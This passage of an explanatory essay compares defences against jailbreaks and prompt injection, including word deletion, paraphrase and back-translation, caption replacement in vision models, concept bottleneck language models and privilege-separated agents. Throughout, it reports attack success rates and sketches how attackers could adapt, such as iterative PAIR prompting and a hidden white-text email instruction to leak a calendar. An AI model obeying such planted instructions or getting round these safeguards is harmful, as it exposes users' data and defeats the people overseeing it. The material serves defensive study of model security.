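| Add a reminder to answer safely | 22.3% |

Deleting a random word accounts for eight of the 22 points that ConceptX gains. A simple reminder works slightly better than ConceptX without deleting anything, and it needs only one run of the model, whereas ConceptX needs many.

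The best version of ConceptX deletes whichever word the answer depends on most, whether or not that word is related to harm, so a harmless question about baking bread might lose the word "bread". A version that deleted the word most related to "harmful" did worse, with attacks succeeding 31.5% of the time. A designer would therefore need a separate detector to decide which prompts to edit. Because only one word is deleted, an attacker could also mention the harmful subject several times in different terms, so that losing one of them changes little. The test used a fixed collection of prompts, none of which were written to survive a deletion.

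### Rewriting the prompt

In a paraphrase defence, one language model rewrites the prompt, replacing all of the attacker's wording, and the protected model answers the new version. This is a bottleneck in the sense that the original prompt never reaches the protected model, but the paraphrase can use any English words.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, compared paraphrasing with a method of their own. Back-translation works from the answer, which an attacker cannot write directly:

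1. The protected model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request produced it.
3. The protected model answers the guessed request.
4. If it refuses the guessed request, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the answer from the first step.

The guessed request states the intent plainly, without the role-play or other disguise. But the method uses it only as a check. The user receives an answer to the original prompt, so back-translation is closer to a detector than to a bottleneck. A stricter design would answer the guessed request instead, but would lose any detail the guess left out.

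How well paraphrasing works depends heavily on the type of attack. On Vicuna-13B, an older open model, it blocked 84% of attacks that add a computer-optimised string to the request, but only 30% of attacks by AutoDAN, which produces more natural text. Paraphrasing removes a meaningless string, much as an ideal concept layer removes faint noise from a picture, but it keeps a misleading story because the story is part of the prompt's meaning. Back-translation blocked 98% of the optimised-string attacks and 96% of the AutoDAN attacks.

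Both methods did worse once the attacker could try out prompts on them. PAIR is an attack that queries a model repeatedly and revises the prompt after each answer. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that each model withstood.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrase, before → after PAIR adapts | Back-translation, before → after PAIR adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 80% → 4% | 94% → 56% |
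| Llama-2-13B | 64% | 90% → 54% | 98% → 94% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36% | 78% → 64% | 88% → 76% |

On two of the three models, paraphrasing did slightly worse than no defence, though by only two and five requests. The scoring was also generous, because Wang and colleagues counted a defence as failing only if GPT-4 rated the answer's harmfulness 10 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Back-translation has another weakness, in a step that prevents needless refusals. If the guessed request matches the answer poorly, the defence discards the guess and returns the answer. An attacker could try to exploit this by asking for an answer in a form so odd that the request can't be guessed from it.

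### Replacing a picture with a caption

Some language models also accept pictures, which gives attackers another way to manipulate them. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that several such models complied with most of a set of harmful written requests when a harmless picture came with them, but refused nearly all of the same requests without it. Training on pictures seems to have left the models' ability to refuse harmful text intact but easy to bypass.

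The ECSO defence first lets the model answer normally, then asks it whether its answer is harmful. If the model replies yes, it writes a caption of the picture, with the user's question in the prompt. It then answers the question again from the caption alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The main test used pictures with a harmful phrase written underneath, such as "hack into someone's bank account", and a question that referred to the phrase without repeating it. Across eight kinds of harm, ECSO raised the average share of harmless answers from 48.8% to 86.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. (The paper prints the first average as 32.1%, which matches neither its eight rows nor its stated gain of 37.6 points.) The caption copied the harmful phrase into text, where the model recognised it and refused to answer. Removing the picture also helped. On a different set of requests, 91.8% of answers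 were harmless when the model received only the caption, compared with 85.6% when it received both the caption and the picture.

ECSO barely changed the models' scores on ordinary questions, but this is weak evidence of how captions affect accuracy, because the models captioned fewer than 5% of the pictures. On the MMBench test, ShareGPT4V-7B captioned 4.24% of the pictures, and its overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. If the whole fall came from those pictures, accuracy on them dropped by roughly nine points. With a general caption written without seeing the question, overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which on the same assumption is a drop of about 17 points on the captioned pictures. In one example, the question depended on where two elephants were standing, and the general caption didn't mention it.

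An attacker can still put any words into the caption by writing them in the picture. If the model wrongly judges its first answer to be safe, ECSO never replaces the picture. ECSO was tested on a fixed set of pictures, so the results don't show how well it would do against pictures optimised to make the self-check or the caption wrong.

### Concept bottleneck language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents the CB-LLM, the language model most similar to an image CBM. One version classifies text and another writes it.

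The classification version is a real bottleneck because a linear classifier predicts the class only from the language model's concept scores. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, for a total of 208 to 476 per dataset. A separate network scores how similar each training text is to each concept, and the language model learns to reproduce these scores.

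Before training, Sun and colleagues correct the scores. They set a concept's score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. The correction brings accuracy up to that of an ordinary model:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | CB-LLM, uncorrected | CB-LLM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
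| News topics (AG News) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

But the correction also puts the label into the concepts. If a positive review complains about high prices, its target for "overpriced" becomes zero, because "overpriced" belongs to the negative class. Any concept with a score above zero therefore reveals the class. The layer learns to classify the text first and then report concepts that fit, so the corrected figures are weak evidence that the concepts alone are enough. The uncorrected model scores one to five points below the ordinary one, which is a better estimate of how much the bottleneck reduces performance.

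A single concept can also determine many labels. When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced" to show that a user can remove an unfair criterion, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. An attacker who found wording that lowered that concept's score could flip the same reviews.

Writing text needs far more information than choosing a class. In the news experiment, the generation version has only four concepts (world, sport, business and technology), and nobody could write an article from four numbers. Sun and colleagues therefore add a second group of units with no assigned meaning. If c holds the concept scores and u the values of the extra units, the model scores every possible next token by

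token scores = W_c · c + W_u · u + constant

The extra units are a bypass, like the 500 unnamed numbers in the hybrid bird model. Without a constraint, they would also learn the topic, and the model could then ignore its concepts. To prevent this, the designer trains a small linear classifier to predict the concept from the extra units, while training the units to make the classifier give every concept the same probability. The designer discards the classifier after training.

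Sun and colleagues set one concept to a high value and checked how often the generated text matched that concept, a measure they call steerability. They also measured the text's perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text more accurately.

| Dataset | Steerability, without the classifier | Steerability, with it | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
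| SST2 | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

So the training makes the model rely on its concepts, but it does not stop an attack, because it removes only the listed concepts from the extra units, and only in a form that a linear classifier can read. In the news model, these units may no longer show that a text is about sport, but they can still carry names, events and instructions. The layer also sits near the end of the network, after the language model has processed the full prompt. Perplexity is a limited measure of how much the design harms performance, since it measures fluency on text written without a prompt, not whether the model still answers questions correctly.

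Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four concept units. Two indicate whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The chatbot classified requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91.37% of the time. These results are promising for monitoring and controlling a chatbot, but neither figure measures how often jailbreaks succeed. Anyone who can edit the control units can also set them to toxic.

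A much larger model has the same problem. Steerling-8B, described by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has more than 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. Its concept layer splits the model's internal vector h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

The vector k̂ is the contribution of the named concepts, û is that of the unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. Substituting the second equation into the first gives h̄ = h, so unless somebody edits a concept, the layer passes on exactly what it received and filters nothing out. The layer does make the model's output easier to explain and steer, which is its purpose.

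Removing ε would make the layer a stricter bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model and kept ε because the model lost too much ability without it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey from 2026, describes the same trade-off for strict bottlenecks in general. If 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 unnamed ones are not enough to write general text well, a short list will not be enough either.

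### Letting only fixed fields through

The bottleneck can be strict for software agents, which are language models that can act, for example by sending email or changing files. Their main security problem is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent handles for somebody else. For example, a product review might contain an instruction to buy a different product. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is usually honest and the attacker is a third party.

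*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends preventing untrusted text from triggering any harmful action once an agent has read it. One of its designs uses a quarantined language model, which has no tools, to read the text, and a privileged model to use the tools without seeing the text. For instance, to find invoices among a user's files, a quarantined model reads each file separately and returns only yes or no. An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but can't use it to make the agent email them the user's other files.

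Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built and tested agents of this kind in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model may pass on only integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance, and ordinary software enforces this format. The quarantined model acts as a concept predictor, and the privileged model receives its output instead of the text.

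| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the attacker's sentences cannot reach the model that acts, even if the quarantined model fails to resist the attack. This is much stronger evidence than a low success rate against a few known attacks. The design does require tight limits on the fields, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a sentence. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of lists.

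The shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is, and uses the median of each. The results provide little evidence about how much usefulness is lost by replacing reviews with scores, because the researchers had to generate the reviews themselves and the agent mostly didn't need them. Its task was to find a product with the requested features and price.

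The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, even though its fields included around 50 categories of bug, the relevant files and line numbers, and the role of each piece of code. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the explanations in the original bug reports. A user may describe what the program should have done, which a category and line number cannot convey.

### A long email in three fields

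Suppose a supplier sends a 600-word email to somebody whose agent manages their calendar. The supplier describes a problem with a delivery van, asks to move Thursday's meeting to Friday at 15:00, and adds that Friday will only work if the user brings a signed contract. White text at the bottom orders the agent to send back the user's calendar for the week. The quarantined model fills in three fields:

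| Field | Allowed values | Value for this email |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | New meeting, change of time, cancellation, other | Change of time |
| Proposed time | One of 63 hourly slots in the week, or none | Friday 15:00 |
| Reply needed | Yes, no | Yes |

There are 4 × 64 × 2 = 512 possible descriptions, which is 9 bits. The email has about 3,600 characters, or nearly 29,000 bits at eight bits per character. The order to send the calendar fits none of the fields, so the privileged model never receives it. The model checks the Friday 15:00 slot and moves the meeting.

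The attacker can still choose among the 512 descriptions. If the white text makes the quarantined model report a cancellation, the privileged model receives a valid but false value and may cancel the meeting. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception. The designer could not test every possible email, but can try all 512 descriptions with a given calendar, see what the agent does, and require the user's approval for any that lead to a cancellation.

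Removing the attack also removed the condition about the contract, so the user may arrive without the contract. A fourth field, "documents needed", would preserve this condition but not an unexpected one in another email. Jacob and colleagues let software copy a free-text description of the meeting into the calendar without the privileged model reading it, so the user can still see the condition. But if another agent later reads the calendar entry, it will also read any instructions hidden in that description.

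### Why open conversation needs free text

Three fields can be enough for scheduling because the agent has only a few possible actions and the designer knows in advance what the choice should depend on. For similarly narrow tasks, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing résumés to facts such as years of experience, and describing a patient's symptoms in a form with no open-ended answers. A customer-service agent can translate each message into one of a few approved actions, such as showing a link to the last order. Applicants can still exaggerate their experience, and customers with an unusual problem will get no help.

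In open conversation, the user's message defines the task. Someone who wants a paragraph translated or a poem improved needs the model to see the exact words, and no designer can list in advance everything people might ask for. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the system cannot take its instructions from a trusted person and restrict only the other inputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular applications.

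Expanding the vocabulary makes the model more useful but also lets an attacker express more harmful requests. A set of concepts rich enough to describe ordinary chemistry homework could also describe a request for an explosive. The bottleneck might still remove a misleading story around the request, but the language model would have to recognise the danger and refuse. A free-text field for anything the list leaves out would restore the lost usefulness, but the attacker would put the jailbreak there.
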